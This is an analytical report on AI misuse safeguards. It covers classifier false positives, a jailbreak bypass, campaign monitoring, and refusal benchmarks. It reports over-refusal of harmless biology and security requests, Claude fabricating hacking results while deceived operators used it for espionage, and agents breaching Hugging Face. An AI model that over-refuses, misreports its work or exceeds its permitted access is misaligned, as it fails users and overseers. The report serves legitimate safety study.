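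By September, Anthropic had relaxed the rule that the Amazon researchers got around. *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that the updated model may look for software vulnerabilities for any user but still may not write exploits. This fits Anthropic's claim in June that the tasks the researchers unlocked were low-risk, and it suggests that much of what the June classifier blocked did not need to be blocked for long.

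### Grading a bypass

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
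- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and how many attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find the technique, from specialist knowledge at one extreme to a public web page at the other.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start working on a fix as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The June proposal gives no method for combining the four scores into one.

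The first criterion makes a jailbreak's score depend on what other developers have released. Amazon's bypass scores low because so many models can do the same thing, and a jailbreak that is serious today would score lower in six months if rivals had caught up. This is reasonable for deciding what one company should fix first, since it measures the harm the jailbreak adds. It works less well for an industry. If five companies have equally capable models with the same vulnerability, each can correctly say that its own jailbreak adds little harm, and none has much reason to fix it first.

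### What legitimate users lose

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which Anthropic presents as a modest burden. It was modest for most people, and a lawyer might never have seen a block, but biologists saw them constantly because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology.

A small outside test shows how blunt this was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous report, describes putting 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them:

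| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so Anthropic's older safeguards did not block any of them. The sample is small and the test covers a single point in time. Even if the true block rate were only 90%, 15 blocks out of 15 would not be very surprising. But this pattern would be very unlikely if the classifiers could distinguish a school exam from weapons research.

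The test's blocked questions also came back as errors instead of going to Opus. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus by default, but businesses that build on the model have to set up that fallback themselves. If they don't, one mistaken block can stop a long automated job that has nothing to do with weapons.

Anthropic fixed the Amazon bypass with a new classifier, which it acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how many more.

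In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on a rewritten constitution that describes harmless uses in detail, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Patients could then ask about their lab results, and students about their coursework, with much less interference. But virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

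Anthropic expects about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, on average, with Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, its programming tool. Some of that drop comes from a rule change that allows vulnerability searches, rather than from better detection of harmful requests. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to an Opus model. Anthropic writes in the updated model's system card that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, so a more capable model can need a less precise safeguard until the classifiers improve.

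Anthropic's announcements omit the two error rates needed to judge the classifiers: the share of harmful requests that get through in normal use and the share of blocked requests that were harmless. The 5% figure counts every session in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly, and the 85% and 60% figures are changes from a baseline that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. In August the company checked only that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous content, so it may now miss more than before.

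To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges users for some blocked requests, but only in the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes. In September 2026 these were biology, distillation and language-model development. Cybersecurity wasn't among them, so its false-positive rate was presumably higher.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the fallback to Opus. He argues that users were never going to get Mythos 5 and would otherwise have used Opus all the time, so a model that sends them back to Opus in 5% of cases is still a gain. Anthropic similarly says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. These are good answers to the complaint that Fable 5 left its users worse off. They don't show that the boundary was in the right place, and a biologist paying for Fable 5 can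 reasonably compare it with what other companies offer.

### Why most blocks fall on harmless users

If misuse is rare, most of the people a very accurate classifier blocks will still be harmless. Suppose users start 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of which are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.

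| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only about 2% of the blocked sessions are harmful. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this share, because it would add one correct block and leave the 5,000 wrong ones in place. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise the share to about 17%.

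The filter may still be worthwhile. It makes about 50 wrong blocks for each correct one, so it does more good than harm if stopping one harmful session prevents more than 50 times the harm a wrong block causes. With a fallback, a wrongly blocked user gets a good answer instead of a very good one. A successful biological attack could kill thousands of people, so even a much worse ratio could be acceptable for biology, though it might not be for petty fraud.

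Blocking is harder to justify when misusers can switch models. If half of the blocked misusers get equally good help from another model, the good done by stopping one misuse session has to outweigh the harm of about 100 wrong blocks instead of 50.

The example also treats each session separately, which makes the classifier look more effective than it would be against a misuser who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because some requests are much easier to recognise than others and attackers learn from their failures. Either way, a company needs to notice when the same person keeps trying.

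### Keeping the conversations

To notice this, a company has to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all conversations with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of business customers who could previously have nothing stored. It promised not to train on the stored data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many small tasks across several sessions and accounts. Checking each conversation and then deleting it therefore isn't enough. Some misusers also steal a legitimate company's login details, and their activity is hard to spot without a record of how that company normally uses the model.

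Banks, hospitals and law firms objected. Many work under strict rules about who may see confidential material, and letting another company hold their data means changing contracts and notifying their own customers. Anthropic worked with more than 100 of its customers to develop an option that lets them keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automatic systems scan the records for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, who decide what to do.

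Anthropic gives up some control under this arrangement. A bank will probably deal firmly with a thief who has stolen its password, but a small company may not investigate its own founder. Anthropic also agreed to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any data storage until the new system was ready. By its own reasoning, Anthropic can't reliably detect the most sophisticated misuse among those customers until then.

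### Who gets the less restricted model

Trusted access is meant to help the professionals whom the classifiers hurt most. It began with Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview to organisations that defend important software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 groups in early June, after an expansion that added power, healthcare and communications organisations. The groups also include companies and nonprofits whose code many other programs depend on, so fixing a flaw in that code can protect far more people than those given access.

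Anthropic has since added two programmes that people can apply to. The Cyber Verification Program is for security teams. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives biologists a Mythos model with looser biology safeguards but leaves the other safeguards in place. This is better than removing all the safeguards, because a vaccine researcher doesn't need help with hacking.

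The biologists had to wait longer, although Anthropic had promised some of them access within weeks of the June launch. In August the company offered scientists free and discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models. It had only just enrolled the first participants in the new programme. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest model as available to vetted organisations through both programmes.

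People without an institution behind them are likely to find this harder. An independent security researcher, a student or a biologist at a little-known university may have equally good reasons to use the model but less evidence to support them. People outside the United States are also likely to find it harder, at least when access starts with American organisations. Only a more precise classifier would help these groups.

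OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* has similar limits. It is open only to select institutions that have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. If every developer runs its own check, a laboratory that wants to use models from several developers may have to pass a separate check for each.

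Vetted accounts still need monitoring, because a criminal who steals a vetted company's password gets the less restricted model. That makes these accounts especially worth stealing. Anthropic stores Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, except those of some customers who already had an agreement that nothing would be kept.

### What a second developer would need

OpenAI already runs a comparable system, so Anthropic isn't the only company that can do this. A smaller developer would find some parts easy to copy and others very hard.

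The basic method is public, and a developer can generate most of the training examples with a model it already has. Computing is probably not the main obstacle. The 2025 classifiers would have added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model, which is a lot for a company that competes on price, but later designs are much cheaper. The developer would also need a fallback model that is good enough to keep users happy but too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic has several, but a company with only one good model would have to refuse flagged requests outright, so each false positive would leave a user with no answer.

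Staff are harder to find. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving people from other teams. Someone who knows virology has to help write the rules, others have to attack the classifiers, and someone has to respond, even outside working hours, when an outsider finds a vulnerability. Outside testing takes both time and money. A developer with 50 employees would struggle to do all this, although it could buy some of it from specialist firms or share the work with other developers.

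The data may be the hardest part to replace. A developer can use artificial examples to train a classifier to recognize dangerous requests, but needs large amounts of ordinary traffic to measure how often the classifier blocks a nurse or a biology teacher by mistake. Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier with advice from experts after two months of public use. A new developer with few users would learn more slowly. It would also have to persuade its customers to let it keep their conversations, or build an alternative as elaborate as the one Anthropic designed with the banks.

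A developer needs this level of protection only if its model can do things that are dangerous and hard to get elsewhere. Many smaller companies can therefore put it off, but perhaps only for months, because capabilities spread quickly. A developer must also be willing to annoy users by blocking some harmless requests. Anthropic could risk this because, at launch, Fable 5 was ahead of its competitors on nearly every test. A company whose model is only as good as several others has more to lose, because its users can easily switch.

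## Influence and hacking campaigns: monitoring users who can switch companies

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time will miss some misuse. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish an article about Iran and draft an email to an editor could be a freelance journalist. If the same person does this under seven false names, it is probably propaganda, but the evidence is spread across other accounts and websites. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ investigators to look for that evidence. They often find a campaign only after it has done some harm, and their main sanction is banning the accounts, which leaves the users free to try another company.

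### The Russian and Iranian influence operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers two such campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian group worked across Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It secretly controlled a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre paid real researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. It published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026).

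According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them make campaign material with it. They did use it to make some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the group's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

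In one case, the operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The Peruvian and Polish press ran stories about the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, the first it has disrupted at that level. It also warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of their success.

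The Iranian group invented seven Western journalists. It used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors, and it placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It also generated batches of social media comments, which few people liked or answered. OpenAI suspects that a firm working for hire was behind the campaign but couldn't identify it.

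In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can make foreign influence campaigns larger and better but considers it uncertain whether those campaigns change public opinion.

The Iranian articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign ran for about 15 months, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout. The Russian operation had been running since at least May 2026, if the operators' account of the Lima emails is right. Coverage of the report doesn't explain how OpenAI first noticed either group. Both groups connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

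Once investigators were looking, the Russians' paperwork revealed much of the operation. Paperwork has revealed covert operations before. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also had it edit status reports about a much larger set of covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group whose work reports showed how it tried to keep its operations from being discovered.

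The October bans took away a writing and translation tool, but OpenAI had no power to close the Social Research Center or remove any articles. Other companies can act against the parts they host. One invented journalist's X and Instagram accounts appeared to be suspended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). There seems to be no public account of what either group did next. Both could probably continue without the tool, since OpenAI found that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

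### The Claude Code hacking campaign

A ban matters more when the model carries out most of the campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of the targets.

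Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and test a way into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes deciding whether to go ahead. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a victim's data, while its operator spent at most 20 minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

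Claude's safety training should have made it refuse, but the operators deceived it about the purpose of the work, and it complied until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. At its peak the group was sending several requests a second, far more than human hackers could manage. Anthropic acknowledges that the group stayed hidden long enough to launch its campaign but doesn't give a start date, so outsiders can't tell whether detection took days or months.

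Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, warned victims and worked with the authorities. The bans took away most of the group's labour, at least for a while, but couldn't recover stolen data. The group also seems to have passed its access to some networks to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude, so the warnings probably helped those victims more than the bans did.

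Anthropic doesn't say where the hackers went afterwards. Most of the hackers' other tools were free security programs, which they connected to Claude through an open standard that other models can use too. So they could probably have continued with any model that was good enough at hacking. There may have been few of those in September 2025, but there are more now.

### Whether banned users come back

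Some influence operations return after a company disrupts them. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reports that the company banned five accounts linked to two Iranian operations it had disrupted the year before. A few months later, the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) listed one of the two, STORM-2035, as a repeat offender.

Stop News, a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in 2024, also came back, but without much success. OpenAI (2025) found that the operation's main X account had 172 followers by August 2025 and that none of the account's posts had more than four retweets.

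Even if banned users don't return, what they built may remain. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank that credited copied research to real scholars. Its website was still online the following week, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

There is also good evidence that operators use several companies' models, which the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes as increasingly common. Stop News, for instance, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Some Chinese-speaking users who wanted help with phishing and malware also looked into DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model. One user OpenAI had banned later appeared in a case that Anthropic published.

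Outsiders have found a similar case. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) identifies a Russian operative in the Central African Republic who was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. The operative works for Politology, an influence network that Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls. OpenAI sees a possible link between Politology and the Latin American operation, whose members asked ChatGPT about the network and claimed credit for some of its stunts. But nobody has shown that the two subscriptions were connected to Latin America.

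There is less evidence about open-weight models. Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* reports that the Chinese operation that planned a campaign against Japan's prime minister also ran AI models on its own computers. These were probably open-weight models, but the operation may have been using them all along. None of these cases shows a group moving to an open-weight model because a company had banned it. They show that many of these groups could easily switch, but not how many do.

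### What one company can see

A company sees only what people send to its own models. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that it could see only the hackers' use of Claude. If operators divide a task among several companies' models, each company may receive only a part with an ordinary purpose. If part of the work runs on the operators' own computers, no company can see that part.

An AI company can nevertheless see connections that others can't. In early 2025 OpenAI found a Chinese operation that posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites. Each site could see what was posted on it, but OpenAI had seen the same users write both the comments and the articles. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, said the company couldn't have connected them otherwise, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

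Banning users is less obviously right when they can switch to another model. While a propagandist uses ChatGPT, OpenAI can watch the operation and warn others about it, but it can no longer do so if the propagandist moves to a model on a private computer. If a campaign gets only a few likes, it might be worth waiting to learn more before banning the user. Waiting is much harder to defend when someone is breaking into a government agency, because each extra day may mean more stolen data.

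### Sharing what each company knows

Companies could see more of these campaigns if they told each other what they found, most simply by publishing it. When OpenAI (2024) first exposed Stop News, it listed four of the operation's website addresses and passed technical details to the authorities and to the platforms where the material had appeared. Anthropic's published reports later helped OpenAI recognise one of its own banned users. But publishing can be slow, and the people a report describes can read it. Anthropic's account of the hacking campaign appeared about two months after the company detected it.

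Private channels can be faster. The main one among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. They publish little about what they exchange, so it's hard to know how often a ban at one company prompts a search at another. The leading Chinese developers aren't members, and neither are most of the small companies that host open-weight models, so a group banned by every member could still use many other services.

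Governments can do more with the information than a company can, because they can combine it with other intelligence, impose sanctions and sometimes arrest people. But they are better prepared for hacking than for propaganda. A 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, but not when they share evidence of propaganda such as a fake think tank. Congress let the law lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. In 2025 the US government also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda.

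Privacy law limits what companies can share. In the EU, an email address or a record of someone's internet connection usually counts as personal data, so a company needs a legal reason to share it and should share no more than necessary. Preventing fraud and protecting a network can be valid reasons, but it is less clear whether stopping propaganda is. US law also restricts when some communications companies may give the government the contents of messages without a court order or similar demand, and it is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. A company can share a website address or a sample of malware much more easily than a conversation, although the conversation may be what reveals the user's plan.

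Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that they didn't expect properly designed sharing of cyber threat information to cause problems. An agreement to ban every user another member bans would be riskier, because competitors would be jointly refusing to serve a customer. It would also be unfair to users, since one company's mistake could lock someone out of every leading model. It seems better for a company to treat a rival's warning as a reason to investigate and then decide for itself.

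### How much monitoring misses

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. About three others escaped if it catches nine in ten, but about 270 did if it catches one in ten. The published cases are consistent with either rate, because they include only the operations OpenAI caught. A rise in the number of cases is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic named more than 30 groups in its September 2026 misuse report, which could reflect more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

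The groups that get caught are also unlikely to be typical. The Russians in Latin America used an American company's servers to write candid reports about their work, and the Chinese hackers sent requests faster than a person could. A more careful group might use a hosted model only for translation and never mention the rest of its work.

Outsiders also find cases in other ways. All Eyes on Wagner found the Russian operative through invoices. Bot Mutiny notes that after an attack on South Korean banks, researchers discovered records of the attacker's Claude Code sessions in folders the attacker had left open to the internet. These cases don't prove that the AI companies missed anything, because a company may ban an account without announcing it.

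They do suggest a way to estimate a detection rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police and security firms found 20 campaigns that used one company's model, and that the company had already banned the accounts behind 12 of them. Its monitoring would then have caught about 60% of such campaigns. The true rate would probably be lower, because careless groups are easier for both the company and outsiders to find. Even so, the estimate would be much more informative than a list of successes, and AI companies could publish it without revealing how their detection works.

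### The cost to ordinary users

Most of the stored conversations that investigators can search belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's 2025 consumer privacy terms allow it to store a conversation for up to two years if its systems flag the conversation as breaking the rules, and some of those flags will be mistakes.

Employees may also read flagged conversations. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and many use them for confidential work. The October investigation relied heavily on internal work documents, the kind that a law firm or newspaper would especially want to keep private. Some of the signs that exposed the Russians are also common among innocent people. A reporter investigating Russian propaganda will ask ChatGPT about the same networks, perhaps in Russian and through a VPN.

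Since 2025 OpenAI has required some business customers to show government ID before they can use certain models. These checks probably deter petty criminals, but they also exclude people without the right documents and put off dissidents who have good reasons to stay anonymous. An intelligence service can supply false papers or pay someone to sign up. The ChatGPT and Claude invoices that All Eyes on Wagner found listed a Western name and the address of a flat in Madrid.

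Country restrictions have much the same weakness. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators there got in with a VPN, while a Russian student without one can't use ChatGPT.

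## The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark: the same harmful requests put to 27 models

Unlike monitoring, safety training still works when a model runs on a private computer, as long as nobody removes it. How much misuse it prevents overall depends on whether most developers train their models to refuse the same things. Researchers can test this by giving the same harmful requests to many developers' models.

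Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announces the first results of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Tech Against Terrorism is a London-based non-profit that helps technology companies and governments respond to terrorists' use of the internet. It funded the benchmark with its own money, and this first run was a pilot.

### How the test worked

The 27 models came from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Four, including Anthropic's Claude, were closed (hosted) models. The other 23 were open-weight, including two that outsiders had altered so that they no longer refused.

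The organisation listed about 150 ways in which terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them. It wrote each request in three versions: one with a harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose, and one presented as coming from a researcher. Every request was a single question in English, with no follow-up or jailbreak. This produced nearly 2,500 graded answers, or roughly 90 per model.

Ninety answers per model are enough to tell a very strict model from a very lax one, but not to rank models with similar refusal rates. If a model refuses half of the 90 requests, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Each model gives only three or four answers for each kind of misuse.

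Tech Against Terrorism regards its results as a floor, because a real user can rephrase a refused request or keep asking.

### What the models answered

The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of cases, they opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. A test that only checked for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count those answers as safe.

About a third of all answers gave usable help, partly because the two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61% of theirs, and at least 27% of their answers were useful to an attacker.

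Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection), planning and autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained their models mainly on the threats they expected people to ask about. But a lower refusal rate for questions about avoiding detection is partly justified, because they are more often innocent than questions about bombs. Journalists and people hiding from a violent partner ask them too.

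### When the user claims to be a researcher

Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, even though the technical content of the request stayed the same. If the two altered models complied regardless of the stated purpose, the rates for the other 25 are about 11% and 38%.

Safety training teaches a model to help legitimate users and to refuse dangerous requests. These aims conflict when someone making a dangerous request claims to be a researcher, and anyone can make that claim.

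Some of the increase may be correct behaviour. Most people who say they are researching terrorism probably are, and a content moderator or police trainer needs answers that a model shouldn't give to someone who has just announced a plan to kill people. A model can reasonably explain to a student how a group recruited its members, but it shouldn't give someone instructions for a weapon just because they say "I'm a researcher", and a single compliance rate doesn't separate these cases.

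The pilot also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have come top.

### Open and closed models

Claude ranked safest along with Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. China's MiniMax was close behind. The two altered models and two from the French developer Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that "open versus closed was not the dividing line".

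That is plausible for this kind of test. A developer can train a model to refuse a plain question whether or not it later publishes the weights. The host's other controls, such as account bans, hardly matter when each test is a single question.

However, four closed models are too few to show whether openness affects safety. If it had no effect, at least one of the four would still reach the top three about 39% of the time, so Claude's high rank is weak evidence either way.

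A larger comparison, *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), did find a gap between closed and open models. It tested 14 models with 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive security information. Most requests used some kind of jailbreak. In English, the closed models refused 61.2% and the open ones 23.2%. The testers had refined many of the jailbreaks against leading American models, most of them closed, which should have made the closed models look worse.

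The gap must have been much smaller for plain requests. When Lee and colleagues asked without jailbreaks, the 14 models complied only 9.6% of the time on average, close to the 11% estimated for the pilot's unaltered models when the user admitted a harmful purpose. Even if the five closed models among the 14 had refused everything, the other nine would have complied with only about 15% of requests. Both findings can therefore be right, because many open-weight models refuse an obvious request but comply more often when the user disguises it.

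Closed products differ widely too. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as users planning violence. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS International, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Gizmodo reported that Meta and Microsoft said they had since made fixes, and that Google and OpenAI said they had newer models in place. Rankings like this can therefore go out of date within months.

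An open-weight model can also outscore a closed one from a leading company. In a test of requests for antisemitic content, Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 scored 84 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75, according to Jewish News' *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism*. But Google's open-weight Gemma-3 scored 57.

### Help beyond a web search

To test the common objection that terrorists can find the same information online, the pilot's testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches for each request and collect what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time. They then graded how much the model's answer added to the search results. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, they also judged accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

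On those subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the search found. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

This is a much better measure than a refusal rate, but it depends heavily on the search, since a weak one would make every model look more dangerous. The number of models that gave "at least one" such answer also depends on the number of questions, because a model that gives one such answer in a hundred will probably be counted if the test is long enough. And the comparison can't show whether a reader could carry out the instructions.

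Experts disagree about how much the extra help matters. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that it will make them more successful, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation behind the benchmark, concedes that a determined person can eventually find most of the information. He worries more about speed and about people who would otherwise lack the time or ability, and he compares a chatbot to a "bomb-making coach" that can answer questions as they arise. If he is right, the benchmark misses much of the danger because it includes no follow-up questions.

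### How often models refuse harmless requests

A model that refuses too much can easily score well on harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar topic. In one pair, the harmless request is for an account of a famous robbery, and the harmful one is for a modern version in which the robbers defeat the security systems. A model's risk score is the average share of the harmful details on a checklist that appear in its answers.

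| Model | Risk score, out of 100 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | under 1% |

Claude was the strictest model and also wrongly refused requests most often. OpenAI's o1 was only slightly riskier but wrongly refused about a quarter as often.

Lee and colleagues used the same kind of pairs with newer models. In English, the closed models refused 7.0% of harmless requests and the open ones 4.6%, a small difference given that the closed models refused 38 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Individual models varied more. Solar Open, from the Korean developer Upstage, refused about 19% of harmless requests. No model had both a risk score below 15 and a wrongful-refusal rate below 2%.

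Developers now look much more alike on risk. On Scale AI's current *Fortress* leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 13.4, Claude Fable 5.2 15.6 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 18.7. Part of this improvement may come from familiarity with the requests, since about half of them are public. The leaderboard has no wrongful-refusal scores for these models. For older models that do have them, Scale AI doesn't count a harmless request as refused if the host's filter blocks it, but it gives a blocked harmful request a perfect score. A host can therefore improve its results with a very crude filter.

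Wrongful refusals also depend on the task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite hateful text without the hate, which content moderators might need to do. Mistral's Mixtral refused 3.7% of requests on one set of texts and 32.5% on another that named more social groups. Two Mistral models were among the most permissive in the terrorism pilot, so a developer's models can be too lax on one subject and too strict on another.

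### Refusals in cybersecurity

The sharpest recent contrast between developers comes from a test of hacking requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) gave ten models 430 software vulnerabilities and three tasks for each: explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. Security experts rated how close each demonstration would bring someone to an attack. Under the main threshold, 587 requests counted as safe and 703 as risky.

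Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. They refused all demonstrations, including the 157 that the experts considered low-risk. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best balance, did slightly worse than a simple rule of explaining every flaw and refusing everything else. The three open-weight models almost never refused, and GLM 5.3 refused none of its 1,290 tasks.

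Even people find the threshold hard to apply. When two experts rated the same demonstration, they disagreed on whether it crossed the threshold about 18% of the time.

These differences come mostly from monitoring, not safety training. The hosts' filters produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so the results resemble the false positives of Fable 5's classifiers. A comparison of closed and open-weight models may therefore be comparing filtered models with unfiltered ones.

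Not every model became more helpful when users gave a legitimate reason. When users claimed a role such as student or security engineer, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, while GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones.

Overly strict refusals can push defenders towards other models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Saebo and colleagues note that leading models refused to help with important parts of the defence, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models.

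### Why the weakest suitable model matters most

An average across the 27 models reflects what a terrorist would get by picking one at random, but terrorists can share what they learn about the models. DW reports that researchers have seen extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted with terrorism or mass violence, involving at least 11 tools.

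If someone can choose among models, the safeguards that matter are those of the least protected model that is good enough for the task. A small model that answers every request may not be good enough, because the instructions it gives may be wrong. Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable.

Saebo and colleagues measured both willingness and ability, by checking whether each model completed a sample of the risky tasks. Their results show how misleading an average can be:

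| Models available | Average success on risky tasks | Success of the most helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | about 25% | 64% |
| The seven closed models | 9% | 41% |
| The five strictest closed models | 0% | 0% |

With all ten models available, an attacker who knows which to use succeeds at more than twice the average rate. If the five strictest developers tightened their controls further, the table's first row would not change. Removing the open-weight models would help, but one closed model would still complete 41% of the tasks. The table doesn't account for bans, which would stop some people from using the closed models for long.

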